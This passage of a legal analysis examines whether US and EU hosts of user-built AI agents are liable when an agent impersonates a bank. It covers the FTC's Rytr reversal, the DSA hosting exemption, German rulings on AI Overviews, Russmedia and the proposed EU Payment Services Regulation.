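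Holyoak focused on harm, noting that the FTC had not alleged that anyone had posted any of Rytr's drafts and that users could edit a draft before publishing it. She also saw benefits the majority had ignored. For instance, a draft that mentions shedding might remind an honest reviewer that her dog has started to shed more.

Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House told the agency in the AI Action Plan to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled the Rytr settlement by a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's consent.

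The FTC reasoned, as the dissents had, that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that nothing in the complaint showed it knew or had reason to know of customers who used the reviews illegally. The unfairness claim failed because the FTC had shown neither a likely injury nor a lack of benefits. Fox Rothschild's *FTC dismissal of settlement with AI company signals shift in enforcement focus* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that condemning a service because somebody might misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty".

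As JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* says, the decision gives companies arguments against a broad use of the doctrine. But nobody opposed the cancellation, and no court reviewed it. Two commissioners, one of whom had dissented from the original order, made the decision, and a later commission could take the opposite view.

### What Rytr means for an agent builder

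A general-purpose agent service faces less legal risk than Rytr's review tool did, because the FTC could hardly call it inherently deceptive. The FTC could more easily say that of a template that invited builders to pose as a well-known company's support desk.

The decision protects a host much less once somebody has complained, because the 2025 order still recognises liability where the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that a particular customer will use the service to break Section 5. A host that receives Larkmoor's screenshot and leaves the fake help desk running resembles the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch*. As in trademark law, it is unclear whether unread automatic alerts give a host "reason to know".

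Two of the arguments that saved Rytr would also fail. Rytr's customers received drafts they could correct or throw away, but a hosted agent's replies go straight to the person being deceived, normally without the builder seeing them first. The FTC also had no example of a published fake review, whereas one customer's saved conversation would prove that the false claim reached her.

The FTC could also rely on *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016) to hold a host liable. LeadClick managed a network of marketers, some of whom promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. The Second Circuit held that a company is liable for others' deception if it knows of the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. A host can delete any agent on its servers, so the dispute would be about whether it knew of the deception. LeadClick also lost its Section 230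 defence, partly because its staff had suggested edits to the fake sites.

The FTC has since returned to platforms, this time focusing on their advertising systems. On 24 September 2026 it asked for public comment on whether to change the Impersonation Rule or take other action to address how platforms optimise scammers' advertisements. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's criticism that platforms profit "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes its criticism that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

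Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the FTC's announcement proposed no specific changes to the rule. The first Impersonation Rule took effect more than two years after its opening notice, so any new duty is probably some way off. It would mainly affect hosts that charge to promote agents.

The White House says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are liable for what they "build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That position is hard to reconcile with the Rytr decision, which narrowed a company's liability for what its customers did with its model. Stanciuc adds that it is unclear whether a model's developer or the business using it would pay when an agent causes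 harm. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

### State law

State consumer statutes often resemble Section 5, but most also let customers sue. Because of Section 230, these statutes matter most where the host's model generated the false statement or the host made one itself.

California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A private plaintiff can recover only money that the defendant obtained from her, so a customer cannot recover her savings from the host if the thief took them. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeal court also refused to hold Visa responsible under this law for merchants who sold illegal lottery tickets, because liability required personal participation in the unlawful practice. The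 state can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

California's Anti-Phishing Act fits Larkmoor's case better. Section 22948.2 of the same code makes it unlawful to use the internet to induce someone to provide identifying information "by representing itself to be a business" without that business's approval. A trademark owner harmed by a violation can claim the greater of its actual losses or $500,000, so Larkmoor has a strong claim against the builder. An individual victim can claim three times her losses or $5,000 per violation, but only from a person who violated the section directly. To recover from the host, she would have to show that the host represented itself to be Larkmoor through its model.

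Disclosure laws mostly address bots that pose as humans, rather than bots that impersonate businesses. Section 17941 of the California Business and Professions Code forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence a vote. An agent that falsely introduces itself as "Larkmoor's AI assistant" discloses that it is artificial but misrepresents whom it works for. Under section 17942, the law imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms, including web hosts.

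Utah's Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act (Utah Code, title 13, chapter 75) bars a company that has violated the state's consumer protection statutes from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. The state must still prove the violation, so the provision matters most for unprompted output, which a host might otherwise blame on the model.

Newer state laws on AI impersonation mainly protect individuals. The law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026) describes states adopting civil and criminal liability for AI content that copies a person's likeness or voice. It advises companies worried about being impersonated to monitor for impostors, which leaves the monitoring to Larkmoor.

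**Suits by attorneys general.** State officials have focused on how chatbots affect vulnerable users. In August 2025, Texas began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, which lets users build chatbots, had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection statute in January 2026, mainly over harm to children. Pennsylvania's case over fake medical licences is closer to the Larkmoor problem, though it relies on a licensing law. An attorney general suing a host over a fake bank would do best to challenge the host's own promises, such as a claim that it reviews every agent before publication, because Section 230 protects the host only from liability for information that others provide.

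### Can the customer recover from the bank?

A customer who cannot reach the builder or the host may try to hold Larkmoor liable, since its name persuaded her. The doctrine of *apparent authority* sometimes binds a business to what someone said in its name without permission. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, requires that the customer reasonably believed the speaker had authority and that her belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Larkmoor, the principal here, has done nothing to suggest that the agent speaks for it, and the impostor's own claims do not count.

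However, Larkmoor may be at risk if it stays silent. Under a related rule in the *Restatement*, a business may be liable if it knows that people hold such a mistaken belief and may act on it, but doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them. A bank that learns of a fake help desk should therefore warn its customers as well as write to the host.

The result differs when the chatbot belongs to the business. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

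Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees.

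*Moffatt* does not support a claim by the customer against Larkmoor, because the bank neither runs nor displays the impostor. She might instead cite it against the host, whose site contains the agent. But Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as the seller of the tickets its chatbot was discussing, and the host sold the customer no banking services. If she pays for a chatbot subscription, she could argue that the host owes her some care over what its model tells her. *Moffatt* would be modest support for that argument, since it is a British Columbia small-claims decision that binds no American court.

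The customer may still get her money back from Larkmoor, because federal law limits her liability for unauthorised payments from her account, whether or not an agent was involved. If the thief uses her credit card number, she owes at most $50. If he uses her details to take money from her bank account, she usually owes no more than $50 or $500, depending on how quickly she reports it, though she can owe more if she waits longer than 60 days. These rules generally do not cover money that the fake help desk persuades her to send herself.

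## Does the EU's hosting exemption cover user-built agents?

In the European Union, the host's main defence is the *hosting exemption* in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. Like Section 230, it protects companies from liability for what their users post, but unlike Section 230, it ends once the host learns of a particular illegal item and leaves it online. It also applies to trademark claims, so the host can use it against both Larkmoor and the deceived customer. The Act binds any host that offers its service to people in the EU, including American companies.

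The hosting exemption very probably covers a fake name and logo that a builder supplied. It is unclear whether it also covers sentences that the host's own model wrote. Two German courts took opposite approaches to AI answers within four days in 2026.

### What the exemption requires

Article 3(g)(iii) of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) defines hosting as storing information that a *recipient* of the service supplies and asks the host to keep. A recipient is anyone who uses the service, so the builder and the customer are both recipients. Under Article 6(1), a host that meets two conditions is not liable for such information.

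First, the host must have no actual knowledge of the illegal activity or content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Larkmoor therefore has less to prove when it seeks damages than when it relies on actual knowledge. Second, a host that gains such knowledge or awareness must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it, though the Act sets no fixed deadline.

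As under *Tiffany*, a host's general knowledge that its service attracts impostors is not enough. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, state this expressly.

Article 6(2) removes the exemption if the user acts under the host's authority or control. Meta could hardly have relied on it for the Taylor Swift chatbots that one of its employees built. Article 6(3) also removes the exemption for some consumer claims against online marketplaces.

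A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the claimant proves a breach of some other rule. This is a real obstacle in the listing version, because under *Google France* a host that merely displays Larkmoor's name probably does not "use" it. The bank would then have to rely on national rules about helping or tolerating another person's infringement, which differ between member states.

### L'Oréal v eBay: neutral and active hosts

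The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued eBay in England over sellers' listings for counterfeits, testers and unboxed products. eBay relied on the hosting exemption in the EU's E-Commerce Directive. The Digital Services Act later adopted that exemption almost unchanged. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (C-324/09, 2011), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the exemption protects a host only if it is neutral, meaning that it processes its customers' data in a merely technical and automatic way. A host loses the exemption for any data that its *active role* lets it know about or control.

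The court said that a marketplace remains neutral if it only stores offers, sets the terms of its service, charges for it and gives sellers general information. It becomes active if it helps a seller optimise the presentation of particular offers, or promotes them. The court left the English judge to decide whether eBay was neutral or active.

Even a neutral host loses its protection against damages if it was aware of facts from which a *diligent economic operator* should have realised that an offer was unlawful, and then failed to act quickly. The test is objective. If an employee reads Larkmoor's complaint, looks at the fake help desk and sincerely concludes that it is genuine, an American court might find that the host lacked knowledge. A European court would ask what a careful company would have concluded from the same facts.

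The test still requires awareness of some facts, so it does not oblige a host to look for them. The court held, however, that it does not matter how the host became aware. A notice can be enough, and so can the host's own investigation.

### The listing

The "Larkmoor Bank Support" listing easily fits the definition of hosting, because the builder typed the name, uploaded the logo and asked the host to store and display them. The Act applies separately to the different parts of a service, so the listing can be exempt even if the agent's replies are not. Running a searchable directory does not change that, because under recital 22, automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations based on a user's profile are not enough to show that a host knows about a particular illegal item.

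Larkmoor's best argument against the exemption is that the host did more than store the listing. If the host's model drafted the name "Official Larkmoor Bank Support" for the builder, the host arguably helped to optimise the presentation of that particular agent. The host would reply that the drafting tool works the same way for everyone and that no employee saw the draft. Both sides can cite *L'Oréal*, which treats automatic processing, but not tailored help, as neutral.

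When a host's staff choose which agents to feature, the host's role is easier to classify as active, because the court gave promoting an offer as an example of an active role. The exemption probably doesn't cover a "verified" badge at all, because the host supplies that information, not the builder.

### The German rulings on AI answers

No known court decision has applied Article 6 to a user-built agent. The closest decisions concern answers that search engines generate. The most detailed of these is LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment dated 28 May 2026.

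The claimants were two related publishing companies. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and accused them of dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. It also linked them to companies they had no connection with. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

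Their lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes two kinds of *Störer* ("interferer"). A direct interferer causes the violation, and a court can order it to stop even if it was not at fault. An indirect interferer only contributes to someone else's violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews deserved the same treatment because they summarise other people's pages and link to them.

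The Munich court held that Google was a direct interferer and denied it the protection of Article 6(1). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports three reasons. The overview used its own words and structure, it contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and protecting Google would have left the publishers with nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had not made the false statements. The court added that only Google could influence the system and its algorithms. It also rejected the argument that users know they must check AI answers, because the overview read as a complete answer and did not indicate that it might be unreliable.

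Google may not repeat most of the statements and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling is only an interim injunction, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. No result is known as of 6 December 2026. Under German procedure, appeals in interim cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so a final answer from that court would require a full trial.

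The finding on Article 6(1) also mattered less to the outcome than it may seem, because the publishers asked only for an injunction and the judges noted that Article 6(4) would leave such claims intact whether or not the exemption applied. The finding would matter much more in a suit for damages.

On 1 June 2026 another regional court, Berlin II, rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges reasoned that users understand these answers as summaries of other websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework. The law firm considers this approach closer to the traditional European distinction between content providers and intermediaries. The two cases raised partly different questions, since a company can be responsible for a false statement without using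 a trademark in its own advertising. But the courts disagreed on whether a generated answer is the operator's own content.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that other German courts lean towards Munich's view. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a search operator could be liable for AI answers under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. The Hamm court held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot on 12 May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could produce the first ruling from Germany's highest civil court on who is liable for a chatbot's statements. However, the practice had deployed the chatbot in its own name, so the Federal Court of Justice could decide the case without addressing Article 6.

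### Instructed and unprompted replies

If the builder instructed the agent to pose as Larkmoor, the host can argue that the builder provided the information, because the host's computers carried out his instruction without any employee's involvement. An ordinary web host does something similar when it runs a fraudster's program that generates a page greeting each visitor by name. That service is still hosting even though nobody typed the full text of the page.

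Larkmoor would answer that the fraudster wrote the program that the web host ran, whereas the agent's sentences come from a model that the host chose or trained. The definition is also limited to the storage of information that a user provided. The builder provided the instructions, but the model generated the reply to the customer. On this view, the exemption protects the host from liability for storing the instructions but not for the agent's replies.

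The Munich judgment helps Larkmoor less than its result suggests. Nobody had asked Google's system to accuse the publishers of fraud, but here the builder ordered the impersonation, so the host is not the only party with influence over the reply. The bank would also have someone to sue, at least on paper, because the builder is liable.

The Munich court also quoted a Federal Court of Justice test, under which a company adopts someone else's content as its own if a reasonable user would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for it. A customer who believes she is talking to her bank thinks the bank, not the host, is responsible.

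The Berlin reasoning does not fit well either, because it depends on users recognising a summary of other people's websites. A customer at a fake help desk sees no websites and does not know that a builder exists.

As under Section 230, the host probably has a stronger claim to the exemption if the model only repeated the builder's greeting than if it invented the details that persuaded the customer. Either way, the exemption ends once the host knows about the agent and leaves it running. Whether the exemption covers the agent therefore matters most for money that customers lose before anyone complains.

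The exemption is weakest when an agent impersonates a business without being prompted to. Under recital 18, it does not cover information that comes from the provider itself. The builder of the general money helper did not supply the claim to be Larkmoor's support team, and the customer supplied only the bank's name, so the claim arguably came from the provider.

A host that rents its model from a supplier has a weaker argument for exemption in the EU than in the United States. Under Section 230, it can argue that the supplier is "another information content provider". The EU exemption requires the information to come from a *recipient* of the host's service, and the supplier is a contractor to that service, not a user of it.

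Some commentators read the definition more broadly. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise its answers. Even if that is right, storing users' feedback does not mean that users provided the answers. The article argues for stricter duties on ChatGPT, not for an exemption.

The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because the chat interface does not always search the web. The designation therefore does not settle who provided a particular reply.

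Without the exemption, a host could in principle owe damages for a claim that none of its staff knew about, if national law makes it liable. The English *Getty* ruling, which emphasises control over a model, suggests that a host could also be liable for trademark infringement. The Munich court left open a possible middle course, in which a duty to check a generated statement might begin only when someone reports it. It did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. It refused to limit such a duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with its sources. A host could likewise compare a reported conversation with the builder's instructions.

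### Russmedia: what data protection law takes away

In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. Such quick removal would normally protect a host under Article 6 and the older rule it replaced.

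In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2 December 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that Russmedia, an online marketplace operator, could not use the hosting exemption against claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The court treated Russmedia as a *controller*, a party that helps decide why and how personal data are used and so has its own duties, partly because its terms of use reserved broad rights to copy, distribute and modify advertisements. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had recommended the opposite result.

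Before publication, the marketplace must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser shows that the person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures to prevent other websites from copying these advertisements. The court did not regard these duties as prohibited general monitoring.

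The ruling concerned the older directive, but Article 2(4) of the Digital Services Act also leaves data protection law unaffected, so the same reasoning very probably applies. That reasoning removes only data protection claims from the hosting exemption in Article 6, which hosts can still invoke against trademark, fraud and unfair-competition claims.

*Russmedia* is of little use to Larkmoor itself. The GDPR protects living people, and the Munich court refused to apply it to the publishers because they were companies. If the agent calls itself "Anna Berg from Larkmoor's fraud team" and displays a real employee's photograph, that employee could bring a GDPR claim, and the exemption would not block it. The duty to check before publication would probably still not apply, because a name, a photograph and a job at a bank are not normally sensitive data. That duty would be more relevant if a builder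 uploaded a clinic's patient records to make a fake clinic assistant convincing.

It is also unclear how far the ruling extends beyond advertising marketplaces. An agent directory with similarly broad terms of use looks comparable, while a host that claims no rights over its builders' material has a better chance of showing that the ruling does not apply to it.

### Making a complaint

Under Article 16, every host must provide an easy electronic way for anyone to report illegal content. The form must let the sender include:

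- an explanation of why the content is illegal;
- its exact location, such as a web address, with further details where the type of content requires them;
- the sender's name and email address;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and diligent way, and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge it. If it used automated tools, it must say so.

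A notice gives the host knowledge under Article 6 only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". For the listing version, Larkmoor can meet this standard by providing the agent's address, the bank's trademark registration and a statement that neither the bank nor any contractor runs the agent. For the instructed version, it should add a saved conversation, because the listing looks innocent. The host can then read the stored instructions. A complaint about the volunteer's "Unofficial guide to Larkmoor accounts" would probably not give the host knowledge, since deciding whether the guide misleads people requires some legal analysis.

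The screenshot from one of forty agents called "Banking Helper" is a harder case, because it doesn't show the agent's exact location. *L'Oréal* may still help the bank, because a host can become aware of illegality in any way, and a court must take even an imperfect notice into account. Larkmoor would argue that a diligent host would have searched the forty sets of instructions for the bank's name. The host would argue that the Act makes the person who complains responsible for locating the content. The American courts that followed *1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com* would probably favour the bank on these facts, but European courts have not settled the point.

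Under Article 17, a host that removes an agent or suspends an account must give the builder a statement of reasons if it has the builder's contact details. The statement must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground for the decision, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to appeal. It must reveal who complained only if that is strictly necessary, as it often is in trademark disputes. Hosts need not give a statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which could include hundreds of fake help desks published by one fraudster.

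These rules give the volunteer more protection than he would have in the United States, where Section 230(c)(2) would make it difficult to sue over a mistaken deletion. On a larger platform, he can also complain free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not decide the complaint using software alone. Larkmoor has the same right if the host rejects its notice.

Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. A bank could apply, but the recitals encourage industry associations to do so and recommend limiting the total number. Larkmoor would probably do better to report impostors through a banking association with that status, or to make its own arrangement with the host, which the Act allows. Priority only speeds up the decision. A vague notice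 from a trusted flagger gives the host no more knowledge than a vague notice from anyone else, and a flagger that sends many poor notices can lose its status.

Under Article 23, a platform must suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see that it is illegal without analysis. An agent that displays a bank's logo and asks for card numbers should qualify, though the host might argue that a layperson cannot tell whether the bank commissioned it. The platform must consider how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's content they make up, how serious they are and, where possible, what the user intended. If a builder hides one fake help desk among ninety recipe helpers, the illegal share is small, but the seriousness of the fraud should outweigh that.

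A fraudster who opens a new account for each agent may never reach the threshold for suspension, because each account has only one violation. Platforms may adopt stricter rules, so the Act does not prevent a host from closing a fraudster's account after one offence. The same article requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. A bank that reports every agent mentioning its name could eventually have its notices go unprocessed.

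Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosts of every size. The rules on trusted flaggers, repeat offenders and internal complaints apply only to *online platforms*, meaning hosts that also spread users' information to the public, and small companies are generally exempt from these rules. An agent that people can reach only through a link may be outside the platform rules even if its host is large. Information counts as public when users in general can easily reach it without further action by the person who provided it, and a builder who has to send out the link is taking further action. The host would still have to handle a notice about the agent.

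### Court orders and voluntary searches

Under Article 6(4), a court can order a host to end or prevent an infringement even if the exemption protects it from damages. The court in *L'Oréal* held that such orders are not limited to infringements that someone has already identified. If eBay did not suspend an infringing seller, a judge could order it to do so, to prevent the same seller from infringing the same trademarks again. A judge could also order measures that made commercial sellers easier to identify, subject to data protection law. Larkmoor could therefore ask for the builder's suspension and for information about who he is, without proving that the host did anything wrong.

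Article 8 limits these orders by barring any general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look actively for illegal activity. The CJEU had already held in *L'Oréal* that an order cannot require a marketplace to watch all its customers' data to prevent every future infringement, or ban all sales of goods bearing the claimant's trademarks. An order to block the word "Larkmoor" throughout the directory would similarly be too broad, because it would also block the shop that helps people set up Larkmoor's card readers.

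Courts can issue narrower orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults against an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of posts identical to one it had found illegal. The order could also cover posts with essentially the same content, provided that Facebook could find them with automated tools and did not have to judge each one afresh. A judge could probably order a host to keep out new copies of the fake help desk on the same basis. Such an order is harder to justify for versions that differ more from the original, because the host has to judge more for itself.

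Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption *solely* because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. According to the recitals, good faith and diligence include taking reasonable steps to keep automated tools reliable and to protect lawful content from unjustified removal. Scanning every new listing for bank names therefore does not by itself give a host an active role. An unreliable filter that deletes honest guides and parodies would put that protection in doubt.

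Article 7 does not protect a host that fails to act on what it finds. Recital 22 lists a host's own investigations as a way to gain actual knowledge, so if an employee finds "Larkmoor Bank Support" during a routine search, the host must remove it promptly or lose the exemption for that agent. It is less clear whether an automatic alert that nobody has opened counts as knowledge or awareness. Larkmoor would say that the host became aware "in one way or another", as *L'Oréal* puts it, and that a diligent company reads its alerts. The host would say that a filter's score is only a suspicion, and that treating every score as awareness would penalise hosts for the voluntary searches that Article 7 is meant to encourage.

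## When must a European host repay deceived customers' losses?

Even when the hosting exemption fails, a deceived customer, or whoever has reimbursed her, still needs a separate rule that makes the host pay. EU consumer law gives her a claim that looks broad but is hard to win. A payments regulation close to final adoption would give her bank a simpler claim. Once it applies, probably from autumn 2028, a host that ignores a notice about a fake bank may have to reimburse the victims' bank for the money it refunded them.

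### When the host looks like the seller

Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act can remove the exemption even if nobody has complained. It applies to online platforms that let consumers make *distance contracts* with traders, meaning contracts made remotely, such as online purchases. Such a platform cannot use the exemption against a consumer-law claim if its presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the information, product or service came from the platform itself or from a user acting under its authority or control.

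Many agent directories fall outside this description because their agents only talk. A directory fits once its agents can sell, such as when a builder charges a subscription or an agent takes an order for shoes during the conversation. If only some agents can sell, the wording is ambiguous. It seems to describe the whole platform, so a free fake help desk on a site with a checkout might count, since its listing is an item of information. But the Act generally treats the parts of a service separately, so a court could limit Article 6(3) to the part where people buy things.

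The required belief is a bigger obstacle for Larkmoor's customer. When she opens "Larkmoor Bank Support", she thinks her bank is answering and has no reason to think the host controls the bank. The bank can also argue, under the trademark test in *Louboutin*, that an apparent partnership is enough, but Article 6(3) lacks the wording that allows this argument.

The provision fits better when the host hides the seller's identity or presents itself as the seller. Recital 24 gives the examples of a platform that fails to show the trader's identity clearly, withholds it until after the purchase, or markets the product in its own name. If an agent posing as a shoe shop takes an order and only the host's name appears on the payment page and receipt, the customer could reasonably think she had bought from the host. An agent posing as the host's billing department would also fit if the host displays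 it exactly like its own assistants.

Even then, she needs a rule that makes the host answerable for the sale, such as the one in *Wathelet v Garage Bietheres* (C-149/15, 2016). A Belgian garage sold a used car without telling the buyer that a private individual owned it. When the engine failed, the garage said it had only been an intermediary. The EU's Court of Justice held that consumer sales law can treat an intermediary as the seller if it did not properly inform the buyer. On that reasoning, the host might have to refund the €120 for shoes that never arrived. The case is little help to a customer whose bank account a thief has emptied, because she bought nothing.

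### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's rough equivalent of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Unlike Section 5, it has supported private claims since May 2022, when member states had to start giving consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation.

The Directive binds traders, meaning people or companies acting for purposes related to their business, and anyone acting on a trader's behalf. In *Kamenova* (C-105/17, 2018), the Court of Justice held that posting eight advertisements for new and second-hand goods did not by itself make a woman a trader. National courts must consider matters such as how regular and organised the selling is and whether it aims at profit. A builder who runs twenty fake help desks for money is probably a trader, but is unlikely to appear in court. The host is plainly a trader in relation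 to its own service. The European Commission's 2021 guidance says that a platform acts as a trader if, for example, it charges commission, sells extra services or earns money from targeted advertising.

But the Directive covers only *commercial practices*, meaning conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. In *RLvS* (C-391/12, 2013), a free German newspaper had printed sponsored articles without the word "advertisement", which German law required. The Court of Justice held that the Directive did not apply to the publisher because, although the articles might have promoted the sponsors' products, they were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the paper. A host would make the same argument about a fake help desk, which promotes nothing that the host sells. The customer's best reply is that the directory itself is the host's product, and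 that the host attracts users by making the agents in it look trustworthy.

If the Directive applies, she can argue that the host fell short of *professional diligence*, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field. A practice below that standard is unfair if it is also likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic decisions. According to the Commission's guidance, platforms should design their sites so that outside traders can give consumers the information the law requires. For an agent directory, diligence might include naming the builder and closing the accounts of known fraudsters. It cannot include monitoring everything users store, because the Digital Services Act forbids general monitoring duties. If her complaint is really about the builder's listing, the host can still invoke the exemption.

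She has a better chance if she claims a *misleading omission*, which means leaving out material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. If the host displays users' agents beside its own assistants and nowhere says that strangers can publish under any name, the omission is the host's own, so the exemption arguably does not cover it. Her claim is weakest on causation, because a clear warning might not have stopped a customer who had just been locked out of her account.

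For unprompted output, the European rules on *misleading actions* are stricter than their American equivalents. An American court might want evidence that the model repeatedly claims to be Larkmoor. In Europe, one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice, whether or not the trader meant to deceive. The Court of Justice held this in *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13, 2015), where a Hungarian cable company had told one subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, which cost him about €18. The court had already held in *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013) that a misleading statement is unfair even if the trader met the standard of professional diligence.

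The reply "You have reached Larkmoor support" misstates who is providing the service the customer is using at that moment, and the Directive lists the trader's identity among the things a practice can mislead about. A host could object that UPC's statement concerned UPC's own contract, while the model's reply concerned somebody else's business. That objection is not very convincing, because the reply also concerns the host's own service.

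However, compensation depends on conditions set by national law. Germany, for example, awards consumers damages only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently, so the claim would again depend on what the host should have done. Few customers who lose a few thousand euros will sue a large technology company on a theory that no court appears to have applied to AI agents. A consumer association could bring a representative action for many victims at once, but the victims would first have to find one another.

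### A claim for the customer's bank

The Payment Services Regulation would avoid most of these difficulties by making the bank refund the customer and then letting the bank recover the money from the host. The article numbers below come from the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (April 2026).

Under Article 78(1a), the host must compensate the bank for "any losses incurred or sums paid" if three conditions are met. First, the host failed the conditions of the hosting exemption for some illegal content that it stored. Second, that content gave rise either to an unauthorised payment under Article 56 or to a payment that the customer approved because of bank impersonation under Article 59. Third, the bank incurred a loss or paid money under one of those articles. Article 78(1a) contains no cap and no formula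 for sharing the loss.

A host that removes the agent promptly after a notice owes the bank nothing. The bank also bears the loss of any money that left the account before the notice arrived, or during the short time that a diligent host needs to act. The provision does not specify who must prove that the host failed to meet the conditions. Its wording makes that failure part of the claim, so the bank will probably have to prove at least that the host had notice. The host's confirmation of receipt should be enough to prove that.

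At least in the instructed version, the bank's claim also does not depend on who wrote the model's reply. The host stored the builder's instructions, and an order to pose as a bank and collect card numbers is illegal content under almost any interpretation. The bank only has to show that these instructions led to the payment. In the unprompted version, the host stores nothing illegal on a user's behalf, so Article 78(1a) may not apply, even though the exemption is weakest in that version. The bank would then have to sue under national law.

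Hosts would also receive many more notices under the Regulation. Article 59a requires banks to inform the host without undue delay, through the Digital Services Act's complaint procedure, when payment fraud originates in fraudulent content published online. Larkmoor would have to report the fake help desk once it traced a customer's loss to the help desk. If the host ignores the report, it risks having to repay the next victim's loss. Other articles require checks on financial advertisers before any fraud occurs.

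The text is not yet law. The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to the Council's own voting results, cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives the date as 5 November, which is wrong because Berryman had published three days before then. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament has listed the final plenary vote for 14 December. Parliament could still reject the text, but that seems unlikely because the same committee backed the deal by 50 votes to 2 in May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

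The Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so no earlier than autumn 2028. Until then, no EU payment rule gives a bank this claim against a host.

### Which payments the bank must refund

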